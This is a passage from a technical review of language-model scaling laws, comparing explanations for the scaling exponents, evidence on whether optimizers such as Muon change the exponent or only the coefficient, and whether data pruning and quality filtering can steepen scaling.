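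The prediction also assumes that models learn quickly within the usable context, which Cagnetta and colleagues say depends on the architecture. They expect shallow networks to violate this assumption and scale worse. On artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, did better than the formula predicts. If something similar is possible for language, an undiscovered architecture or learning algorithm could have a larger exponent on the same text.

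### Softmax, superposition and averaging

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper by Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, combines three mechanisms in one formula with fixed exponents:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The width m is the number of values in the vector that represents each token inside the model, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the floor.

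The time exponent comes from softmax, the function in a model's last step that turns a score for every token in the vocabulary into probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, start from the fact that text often has only a few likely continuations. To match such peaked probabilities, the model must spread its scores far apart. As the spread s grows, most predictions become settled, and the remaining loss comes mainly from contexts in which two tokens are nearly tied. The share of contexts that are close enough to matter is proportional to 1/s, so the loss is too. The slope that drives training is then proportional to 1/s², which means

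ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

The derivation uses only two properties of the text, the peaked probabilities and the existence of near-ties. In the paper's one-layer toy model, flat target probabilities gave roughly exponential improvement instead of a power law. The paper reports exponents near 1/3 in Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, and in the OLMo models. However, the spread of scores in Pythia stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The derivation does not cover that stage, and the paper offers only a heuristic explanation for it.

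Width matters because a model has far more to represent than it has dimensions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens may share a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' vectors must overlap, which is called superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that in a model of width m, the squared overlap between these crowded vectors is at least about 1/m, and that the resulting interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m. Their toy model followed this law for a wide range of feature frequencies. With strong weight decay, however, it represented only the most common features, and the exponent depended on the data, as in the theories of common and rare skills. The weight decay setting therefore determined which kind of explanation was right for the toy model.

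Language models appear to have strong superposition even when trained with ordinary weight decay. Across four model families, the fitted width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that these measurements concern the output layer and do not identify what causes loss scaling throughout the network. It recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds to changes in width or feature statistics.

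In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) attribute the depth term to averaging across layers. They found that most middle layers in Pythia make small changes of similar size, and that these changes are smaller in deeper models. They infer that the layers act like noisy estimates of the same correction. Averaging ℓ independent estimates shrinks the typical error as 1/√ℓ, so the loss, which depends on the squared error, falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead took successive steps along a smooth path, the loss of a well-trained model would fall as 1/ℓ³. Their fit to the Chinchilla data gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which is far from 3 but too imprecise to establish that the value is 1.

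These terms imply the standard scaling law. The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ. At the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, so both of their terms fall as N^(−1/3). In single-pass training, every step uses new text, so data grow roughly in proportion to τ and the data term falls as D^(−1/3). With both exponents equal to 1/3, the formula αβ/(α+β) gives 1/6, so the best achievable loss approaches its floor as compute^(−1/6). This exponent, about 0.167, is between the 0.15 and 0.18 of the original and corrected Chinchilla fits.

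### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore tested their formula on published results from Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, another family of language models. They fixed the exponents for the main fits, then let them vary as a check:

| Exponent | Theory | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 | – | – |
| Data | 1/3 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
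| Width | 1 | – | 0.87 ± 0.06 | – |
| Depth | 1 | – | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
| Model size | 1/3 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponents for time and data are close to the theory. In both Chinchilla and Farseer, the best loss at each budget also followed compute^(−1/6) closely. But the Farseer size exponent falls below 1/3 by more than three times its stated uncertainty, and the Chinchilla width exponent falls below 1 by about twice its uncertainty.

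The stated uncertainties are probably also too small. Liu and Gore excluded 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs because they judged that these had trained too little for the formula to apply. They chose how many to exclude by minimizing the uncertainty of a fit that already assumed the theoretical exponents, which could favor the theory. The earlier depth study by Liu and Kangaslahti's group fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and got a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01. The choice of runs and fitting method can therefore shift the exponent by more than its stated uncertainty.

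Pythia gives much weaker support for the width and depth terms than for the time term. Liu and Gore excluded the two smallest models, fixed the exponents, and fit three constants to the six remaining final losses. They acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive.

Even if the exponents are universal, developers still have to measure the coefficients for each recipe. The optimal number of tokens per parameter is the cube of a ratio of two coefficients, so a 10% increase in that ratio raises the optimum by about a third. The fits give 36 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, 21 for Farseer and 60 ± 38 for Pythia. The Chinchilla figure is well above the usual advice of about 20, although both come from the same data.

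### Testing the explanations against each other

The two accounts disagree most clearly about the effect of adding data. Cagnetta's group derived an exponent between 0.14 and 0.19 from language statistics, which means that doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by 9% to 12%. Under the other account, the exponent is 1/3 and doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by 21%. With a thousand times more data, the reducible loss would fall by a factor of about 3 under the first account and 10 under the second.

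*Neural Scaling Universality* suggests that both explanations are right, but at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax has little effect, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent approaches 1/3. This fits the Pythia curves, whose earliest checkpoints do not follow the later trend. It would also make short test runs misleading, since the exponent they measure might not apply later in a long run.

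The experiments also measured different things. Cagnetta and colleagues gave their models enough capacity and compute that only the amount of text limited them, while the Pythia curves show progress during a single pass through the data. A single pass through a fixed amount of text cannot beat the best possible use of that text by the same kind of model. The faster single-pass law therefore cannot continue forever on a dataset where the slower data-limited law also holds. Either the exponent from language statistics rises at larger scales, or single-pass training eventually slows down. The fitted floor could also include a slow decline that looks almost constant over a limited range.

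A tail index of 1.5 also gives an exponent of exactly 1/3, so an exponent near 1/3 does not by itself favor softmax. A better test would train the same recipe, in a single pass, on texts with very different statistics. The data-driven theories predict that the exponent will differ between these texts, while the fixed-mechanism theory predicts 1/3 for all of them. Existing results only approximate this test. Chinchilla and Farseer found similar exponents on different data, but both used broad collections of text that may have similar statistics. TinyStories and WikiText have different predicted exponents, but the gap of 0.044 is less than twice its combined uncertainty.

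### When a new recipe could escape

The disagreement matters little for ordinary changes to a recipe. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep architectures may share the same exponent on a given dataset and differ only in their coefficients. *Neural Scaling Universality* predicts the same for mixture-of-experts models, and treats switching from Adam to Muon as a constant speedup. Clark and colleagues' law, in which the exponent changes with the number of experts, is a possible counterexample, but it omits the floor, and this can distort exponents.

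The case for recipe-independent exponents is therefore reasonably strong for deep networks that predict natural text through softmax in a single pass. Each explanation also has conditions that a new recipe could drop:

| Source of the exponent | Change that could alter it |
|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | A representation with fewer dimensions |
| Frequencies of skills | Text with a different balance of common and rare patterns |
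| Correlations and context | Different text, or a learner that needs less data to use distant tokens |
| Softmax | An output step that avoids scoring the whole vocabulary, or an optimizer that outperforms plain gradient descent |
| Superposition | Training that makes the model represent only common features |
| Averaging across layers | An architecture whose layers build on one another |

Some of these changes are close to current practice. TinyStories is machine-written, and a recipe that relies on such text might change the statistics that the data-driven theories depend on. When data is repeated, training time no longer tracks the amount of new text, so an exponent for one would no longer apply to the other. Replacing softmax over the whole vocabulary would depart further from current practice, but Liu and colleagues propose it as a way to change the loss scaling fundamentally.

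Supporters of fixed exponents leave open whether better values are possible. Liu and Gore call today's language models one "universality class", a term from physics for systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents, and they expect that other classes exist. As preliminary evidence they cite *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied a toy model that had to pass many features through a narrow layer. The model's loss fell with training time at an exponent of about 1, whatever the data statistics. If a language model could match that, doubling the training time would halve the part of the loss due to incomplete training, instead of cutting it by a fifth.

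## Whether a better optimizer changes the exponent or only the speed

If *Neural Scaling Universality* is right that switching from Adam to Muon brings only a constant speedup, scaling laws fitted with AdamW need at most a fixed correction. If a better optimizer raises the exponent instead, forecasts based on AdamW runs will underestimate performance by a growing margin as models get larger.

### Preconditioning

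Plain gradient descent learns some directions in the data much faster than others. On a simple quadratic loss, each step multiplies the remaining error in direction i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the variance of the data in that direction. Training becomes unstable if ηλᵢ exceeds 2 in any direction, so the direction with the most variance limits the learning rate for all the others. If λᵢ = 1/i² and η = 1, gradient descent learns the first direction in one step, but the thousandth direction, with a variance of one millionth, takes about a million steps.

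A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step so that the optimizer learns rare, low-variance directions at closer to the speed of common ones. The full natural gradient uses the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which makes all the speeds equal. Using the inverse square root instead narrows the range of speeds from a millionfold to a thousandfold, so the thousandth direction takes about a thousand steps.

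Adam is a cruder preconditioner because it ignores correlations between parameters. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon writes the averaged gradient for a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the singular directions. Muon then steps along UVᵀ, which sets every strength to one. SOAP, a related optimizer, rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back.

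### Steeper scaling at a fixed number of steps

In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured the effect of preconditioning in random-feature regression, a standard theoretical model of scaling. The network's hidden layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the output weights, which makes the task a linear regression. The i-th input variance is i^−(1+s), so a larger spectral exponent s means the variance is spread less evenly. Natural language has an s of about 1.

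They trained models with 25 to 5,000 features, using five optimizers, six values of s and 10 random seeds. They then fitted test loss ∝ N^−α to the five largest sizes. These are the exponents for four of the optimizers, with 95% intervals:

| Optimizer | s = 0.25 | s = 1.0 | s = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 ± 0.041 | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 0.014 ± 0.027 |
| Per-parameter scaling (stand-in for AdamW) | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 0.052 ± 0.043 |
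| Inverse square root (stand-in for Muon) | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 0.221 ± 0.022 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 0.205 ± 0.025 |

At s = 1, doubling the model's size cuts the loss by 8% with gradient descent and 20% with the natural gradient. The gap is small when the variances are more even, as expected from the argument for preconditioning. The fifth optimizer, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, gave results too noisy to interpret.

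The comparison is very uneven because Ramani and Jain computed the natural-gradient result by solving the regression directly, while every other method got 2,000 steps at every model size. Gradient descent would reach essentially the same solution if it ran long enough, so the gap comes from unfinished training. At s = 1 and 5,000 features, gradient descent's loss was still about 86% above the best possible. In the simplified example above, 2,000 steps are enough to fit only about the first 45 directions, however many features the model has. Adding features therefore helps little, and the fitted exponent drops.

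Gradient descent did not follow a clean power law either. A straight line on log-log axes explained only 81% of the variation at s = 1. The model also leaves out feature learning because its hidden layer is fixed. In a real network, feature learning might even out the directions by itself.

A related effect does appear in language models. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measures how many directions a feed-forward layer uses for the least frequent part of the data as the layer gets wider. Across all the learning rates tested, the highest reliable exponent for AdamW was 0.44 and the lowest for Muon was 0.80. At those exponents, doubling the width would increase the number of directions used by about 36% with AdamW and 74% with Muon. These exponents describe capacity, however, and the difference may not carry over to the loss.

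### The same data exponent after tuning

In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (2026), Lee, Basil and colleagues asked whether the one-third law that softmax produces under SGD also holds for other optimizers. They trained a student, a single softmax layer, to predict which of 128 classes a fixed teacher layer ranked highest. Every batch was new, so the number of examples, D, grew with the number of steps, t. They compared SGD, Adam, three optimizers between those two, Muon, and SignGD, which uses only the signs of the gradients.

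Lee and colleagues split the loss into two parts, based on the overall size (the norm) and the direction of the student's weights. The radial part is the loss a student of the same norm would have if it pointed exactly in the teacher's direction. It remains because the student's probabilities are not yet sharp enough, and it shrinks as the norm grows. The tangential part is the extra loss that arises because the randomness of small batches keeps pushing the student in a slightly wrong direction.

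In a single run, the two parts fall as t^−α_r and t^−α_t. The exponents were 0.35 and 0.33 for SGD, but 0.48 and 0.08 for Adam, which sharpens its predictions faster and corrects its direction much more slowly. For all seven optimizers they came within a few percent of the relation

2α_r + α_t = 1

The relation arises because gradients shrink as the norm grows, and adaptive optimizers compensate by amplifying their steps. If the amplification grows as the norm to the power q, the analysis gives α_r = 1/(3 − q) and α_t = (1 − q)/(3 − q), which satisfy the relation for any q.

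Tuning then removes the difference between optimizers. A higher learning rate makes the norm grow faster but lets in more noise, so at a fixed batch size

radial loss ∝ (ηD)^−α_r and tangential loss ∝ η^(2α_r) D^−α_t

The best learning rate keeps the two parts in a fixed proportion, which requires η^α_r ∝ D^((α_t − α_r)/3). Substituting this into either expression gives

loss ∝ D^(−(2α_r + α_t)/3) = D^(−1/3)

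For SGD the best learning rate hardly depends on D, while for Adam it fell as about D^−0.25 in the experiments. A fixed learning rate therefore gives each optimizer a different loss curve, even though the best achievable loss at each budget falls with the same exponent, 0.341 for both SGD and Adam. Six of the seven optimizers had exponents within 2.5% of one-third. SignGD came close only when Lee and colleagues also tuned the batch size. Learning-rate schedules with a limited peak left the exponent near one-third, although cosine and similar schedules lowered the loss by 30% to 60%.

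The model has one layer, no weight decay, and a single right answer for every input, so its result may not extend to a full transformer. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports contrary evidence: in a language model with about 100 million parameters, loss fell faster with data under Muon than under SGD, even with the learning rate tuned for each budget. But the tuning used the same seven learning rates for both optimizers, and the highest was 0.008. In Lee's experiments SGD needed rates about a hundred times higher than Adam's, so this range may have been too low for SGD. The comparison also leaves out AdamW, the optimizer Muon would replace in practice.

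### Why the two toy models disagree

Ramani and Jain varied the model's size, kept the number of steps fixed, and set most learning rates by a formula, so their size exponent includes the effect of unfinished training. Lee and colleagues kept the model fixed, varied the amount of data, and chose the best learning rate for each budget, so their data exponent excludes the effect of poor tuning. Both results can be correct, but neither establishes that Muon has a better exponent than AdamW in a well-tuned language model.

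Differences in the data explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Lee's group used inputs with equal variance in every direction, but also tested power-law variances like Ramani and Jain's. The exponent still reached one-third in those tests, but it took larger budgets when the variances were very uneven. A preconditioner could therefore appear to improve the exponent in small experiments and then lose that advantage as budgets grow.

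### Muon against AdamW in language models

Measurements on language models up to about 1.5 billion parameters conflict. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the training compute, a compute multiplier of about 1.9. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gain that shrank from about 1.4x at 100 million parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. If that decline reflected a real difference in exponents, and data grew in proportion to model size, Muon's exponent would be about 5% lower than AdamW's, whereas Ramani and Jain's model predicts that it would be higher.

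Wen and colleagues also fitted a separate scaling law to each optimizer and predicted that Muon would do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted laws give losses of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. This difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit, so the prediction is weak evidence that the curves cross there.

Poor tuning of the larger models could produce the same decline. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted Muon's learning rate for each layer's shape and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, the matrix optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its advantage fell below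 1.1x at the largest size. By their estimate, a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute, so small tuning errors can hide an optimizer's whole advantage.

Comparing the fitted exponents directly is also unreliable. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted each optimizer separately and got data exponents of 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, which seems to favor AdamW heavily. But a lower exponent with a lower coefficient fits nearly the same losses, and removing single runs shifted both together. They then used AdamW's exponents for all five optimizers and fitted only how much each optimizer multiplied the effective model size and data.

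Using this shared law more than halved the error in predicting the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from smaller ones. Training with Muon was equivalent to having 2.08 times as much data in one model family and 1.41 times as much in the other, with almost no change in effective model size. This is good evidence that a coefficient captures most of Muon's benefit, but the shared law fits the measured Muon runs less closely than a separate law does, so a small difference in exponent remains possible.

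The strongest case for a gain that grows with scale comes from ADANA, an optimizer introduced in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026). In theory such a gain is possible, because Nesterov momentum raises the exponent for training steps by 1 on noise-free quadratic problems, though it can diverge when batches are noisy. ADANA is a damped version of this method that averages gradients over a longer period as training goes on. In tests from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, its compute multiplier over AdamW increased with scale, reaching about 1.4, while Muon's advantage shrank. ADANA's advantage also shrank with scale when one damping constant was set to 0.75 instead of 0.85. A search that tested only small models could easily choose 0.75.

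### Larger models in 2026

In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models and got almost identical exponents, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and their own variant of Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the variant. The variant keeps the magnitude of each weight matrix fixed while learning its direction, learns separate scaling factors for rows and columns, and uses no weight decay or warmup. Even this larger departure from the standard recipe seems to have changed only the scaling law's coefficient.

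Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, trained models with up to about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly an eightieth of DeepSeek's run. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active for each token, and trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with batches twice as large, which normally reduce how much a model learns from each token. Its average score was higher on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). These runs show that Muon can keep its lead well beyond 1.2 billion parameters, but they don't establish a trend with scale, because Khona and colleagues reported no compute multipliers and chose learning rates by matching the size of the updates instead of tuning each optimizer fully.

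Batch size may also explain some of the conflict between studies. Muon works better than AdamW with very large batches, and Khona's standard batch size was 25 million tokens. Ferbach used about 65,000 tokens and Qiu about 120,000, so these two studies may understate Muon's advantage in large training runs.

Very long training narrows Muon's lead over AdamW but does not necessarily remove it. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), a 130-million-parameter recurrent model trained on 19 times the usual amount of data ended with a loss of 2.885 when Muon trained its output projections, compared with 2.903 with AdamW alone, based on a single run of each. A lower pretraining loss may also not produce a better model after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that AdamW models did better after fine-tuning once there was enough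 pretraining data, and that larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter.

For Muon, the evidence favors a change in the coefficient, with a speedup of roughly 1.4x to 2x in most of the well-tuned comparisons, though the speedup may still shrink slowly with scale. Another team needs to test ADANA's growing advantage, including at larger sizes, before anyone treats it as a better exponent.

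### The experiment that would decide it

Ramani and Jain propose training transformers of four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with both AdamW and Muon. Half the runs would use ordinary web text and half data altered to make the variances more even. If preconditioning raises the exponent by helping the model learn rare directions, Muon's advantage in slope should shrink on the altered data. At six operations per parameter per token, the 16 runs would take about 10²¹ operations, far more than the paper's estimate of 4 × 10¹⁹ but a tiny fraction of DeepSeek's run.

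That design tests the mechanism well, but it covers only about a hundredfold range of compute and relies on a formula to set the learning rates of the larger models. A decisive version would span at least a thousandfold range and retune learning rate, weight decay and batch size for each optimizer at every size, with several random seeds. It would also vary model size and data separately, since the two toy models concern different exponents. The researchers would plot the compute multiplier, which would stay flat if only the coefficient had changed. Over a thousandfold range, a 5% difference in exponent would change the multiplier by a factor of about 1.4. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to only about 2% in loss, so errors from tuning and random seeds would have to be well below that. The researchers should then publish a forecast from each fitted law before training one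 much larger pair of models to check it.

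## Data selection as a way to change the scaling exponent

Changing the optimizer seems to affect mainly the coefficient of a scaling law, but changing the data could in principle also change the exponent. In some simple models, the error of a learner that trains only on informative examples falls exponentially with their number, instead of as a power law. Developers of language models already discard most of the web text they collect, but this filtering could lower the coefficient without changing the exponent.

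### Why most added examples are redundant

Suppose a learner must find an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1, and each training example is a random number labeled "above" or "below". After n examples, the learner knows only that the cutoff lies between the nearest example on each side, a gap about 2/n wide. A new random example helps only if it lands in that gap, so most examples add nothing and the error falls as 1/n. If every new example fell in the middle of the gap, each one would halve the error, and ten would cut it about a thousandfold.

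The theories of common and rare skills imply something similar for text. In the simplest version, the chance that a new example contains an unfamiliar pattern falls as fast as the loss. With a tail index of 1.5, after the first million examples, only about one in a hundred would contain an unfamiliar pattern.

### Pruning in a teacher-student perceptron

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) built a theory of data pruning, which means discarding examples before training. They studied the perceptron, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of N input values and outputs its sign. A fixed "teacher" perceptron labels a pool of random examples, and a "student" perceptron learns the teacher's rule from those labels.

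The method first trains a probe student briefly to rank the examples. An example's margin is the probe's weighted sum multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. Examples with large margins are easy, and those with small or negative margins are hard because they lie near the probe's decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. The method then keeps a fraction f of the pool and trains a new student only on that fraction.

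Which examples to keep depends on the size of the pool relative to N. When data is scarce, easy examples help the student learn roughly where the boundary lies, and keeping only hard ones does worse than choosing at random. When data is plentiful, the student learns the boundary's rough position anyway, and hard examples help it place the boundary precisely.

With randomly chosen examples, the error falls in inverse proportion to their number. Keeping only the hardest examples makes the error fall exponentially at first, but if the fraction kept, f, is fixed, the error then settles into the same power law. The exponential improvement lasts only if f shrinks as the pool grows, so that every kept example still adds new information.

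It also requires a perfect ranking, which in this model means already knowing the teacher. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and the error returns to a power law. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Both probes are fairly good, since a perceptron misclassifies a share of inputs equal to its angle from the teacher divided by 180 degrees, or about 6% and 11% here.

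### Weaker results on images

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best strategy switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the pool grew. On CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, a much larger collection, error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger pools more heavily. This depended on how well the probe ranked the examples. On SVHN, error still fell no faster than a power law when the probe had trained for 4 passes through the data, but this limit disappeared when it had trained for 40.

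On ImageNet, most ranking methods that had worked on small datasets did poorly, and the best could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. ImageNet's creators had already removed many uninformative images, so raw data might allow more pruning. But an exponential law requires keeping 30% or less of the data, and *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score examples individually generally fail in that range.

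### When a smaller dataset is better

Real training labels often contain errors, especially when a model wrote them. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends the theory to such labels using three linear classifiers: the true labeling rule, a generator that labels the training data, and a pruner that selects from it. The paper derives the exact test error in the limit where the number of examples and the input dimension grow together. When data is plentiful and the pruner is nearly perfect, it is best to keep hard examples if the generator is also nearly perfect and easy ones if it is flawed.

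But pruning does not always help. In simulations that compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones, training on everything gave the lowest error when data was scarce or the generator was poor, and heavy pruning did so only when data was abundant and the generator was strong. On ImageNet, where a trained model both labeled and selected the images, the best strategy switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as that model's training set grew from 160,000 images to 1.2 million.

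Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain why more fine-tuning data helps on some mathematics problems and not others. One language model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen problems, compared with 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full set of 59,000 from which they came. On the hardest AIME questions, however, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They attribute the difference to the model already being strong on typical problems but weak on the hardest. This is plausible, but they fitted the explanation to results that were already published, and the larger sets used for the hard questions also came from different sources. The small fine-tuning sets also relied on a very large amount of pretraining data. The theorem about hard and easy examples compares strategies that keep the same fraction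 of the data, so it does not show that pruning changes the exponent.

### The universal compression theorem

In *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) replace many examples with a few weighted ones that have nearly the same effect on training, instead of ranking examples by difficulty. They object that Sorscher's theory assumes the true rule is known.

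The method works because the training loss is a sum over examples, so their order does not matter. A smooth function of this kind depends on the examples only through their moments, which are averages such as the mean, the variance and higher-order versions. The algorithm finds a cluster of similar examples, drops some, and reweights the rest to keep the first k moments the same. If each example has m dimensions, (m + k)!/(m! k!) weighted examples are always enough to do this. For a cluster of width r, the remaining error is proportional to r^(k+1), which is very small for tight clusters, and clusters become tighter as the dataset grows.

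The theorem states that, for large enough k, this procedure can compress d examples to d^s for any s between 0 and 1, with an error that vanishes as d grows. Suppose the reducible loss originally falls as d^−α. The compressed set has n = d^s examples, so d = n^(1/s) and

reducible loss ∝ n^(−α/s)

With s = 1/2, the exponent doubles. The strongest possible compression keeps only about (log d)^m examples, which makes the loss fall as exp(−c n^(1/m)) for some constant c.

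Wang and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned a function of two inputs from noisy labels. Compressing d examples to 16√d roughly doubled the measured exponent, as predicted. They needed to match only six moments, although their worst-case bound requires about 13.

The number of weighted examples a cluster may need rises steeply with dimension. For m = 10 and s = 1/2, the worst-case bound requires k = 30, and a single cluster may then need about 850 million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is too slow and memory-intensive in high dimensions. They cite estimates that language has an effective dimension of about 10, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a GPT model. The theorem is strong evidence that a better exponent is possible in principle, but it does not yet provide a usable method for text.

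### Quality filtering for language models

Language-model developers use much cruder methods. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) released a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared ways of filtering it with the training recipe fixed. The best filter was a simple classifier that used words and word pairs to recognize text resembling a chosen set of good examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text performed about as well across 53 tasks as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained with 6.6 times as much compute. The two models differed in more than their data, so filtering may not explain the whole difference in compute.

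Dataset rankings were fairly stable across scales. Results for 400-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those for 7-billion-parameter models, and results at 3 billion had a correlation of 0.98. But stable rankings don't show whether the exponent changed. At every scale, the benchmark supplied a pool about 57 times as large as the training set. In Sorscher's theory, keeping a fixed fraction of the data does not change the exponent, so this design was unlikely to reveal a better exponent.

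*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, which selects documents that resemble the practice questions of standard tests. From more than 500 training runs, the paper estimates that training on unfiltered data takes 4.7 times as much compute as training on BETR's selection to reach the same average score. Training on data from the DataComp-LM filter takes 1.8 or 2.5 times as much, depending on the pool of documents being filtered. The gain over unfiltered data varied by task, from 1.8x on WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, to 10.4x on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions.

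### How filter value changes with compute

A data filter that helps a short training run can hurt a long one. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows this with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million pairs, a popular filter kept the best 10%. When training processed 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million, training on the unfiltered pool worked better, because a model trained on the filtered data had by then seen each pair about 35 times.

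The paper models error as an^b + d, where n is the number of samples seen and b is negative. Each quality level has its own b, which starts out more negative for better data and shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the data is repeated.

Strict filters also lose value with scale when no data is repeated. In the BETR experiments, language models saw each document only once, and the best share of text to keep still grew roughly as compute^0.25, from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to about 30% at 10²³. Extrapolated, the fitted formula would keep over half the pool for a run of DeepSeek's size and all of it at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, although the paper cautions that another curve may fit better at such extremes. An exponential law requires the opposite trend, with increasingly heavy pruning as data becomes more plentiful.

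Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found an extreme case of this trend in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models on a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Large models even benefited from added documents whose words had been shuffled, probably because related words still appeared together.

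Much of this result comes from a shortage of data. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of one billion tokens would repeat them about 70 times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the full 240-trillion-token pool, training on unfiltered data would overtake training on data from RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. It is also far above the point where the BETR formula reaches 100%, partly because the BETR study started from text that others had already cleaned. Neither extrapolation is precise, but both imply that a fixed filter's compute multiplier shrinks with scale.

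### Whether the curves are comparable

Filtering changes the text the model learns to predict. Simple, repetitive text gives a low loss even if the model learns little from it, and the irreducible loss E also depends on the text. A steeper curve on filtered data might therefore mean only that the text is easier to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly objects that the relationship between loss and performance on practical tasks no longer holds when the data changes.

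Researchers can avoid the most obvious error by testing every model on the same material, as Sorscher's group did with images and Mohri's group did by measuring loss on three fixed collections of text. But the result still depends on the choice of test. At 7 billion parameters, a model trained on data that BETR selected with ten standard tests as its target scored 66.5 on those tests, compared with 64.8 for a model trained on data from the DataComp-LM filter. On 39 other tests, the BETR model scored 44.2 and the DataComp-LM model scored 46.3. Relative to the DataComp-LM filter, BETR would therefore have a compute multiplier above 1 on the first set of tests and below 1 on the second, so an exponent measured after filtering is meaningful only for a stated test.

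### Counting the data searched

Measuring the scaling exponent against the number of examples kept leaves out the examples that had to be searched. In the cutoff problem, finding a random number inside a gap of width 1/n requires searching about n random numbers. Each kept example halves the error but doubles the search, so the error still falls only as one over the number searched. Similarly, in compression, the weighted set is meant to reproduce the result of training on all d examples, so the loss still falls as d^−α when measured against d.

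The supply of web text limits how long a better exponent could last. With s = 1/2, doubling the kept set requires a pool four times as large. Doubling the set kept from a pool of 240 trillion tokens would therefore require 960 trillion, but Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion for all available web text.
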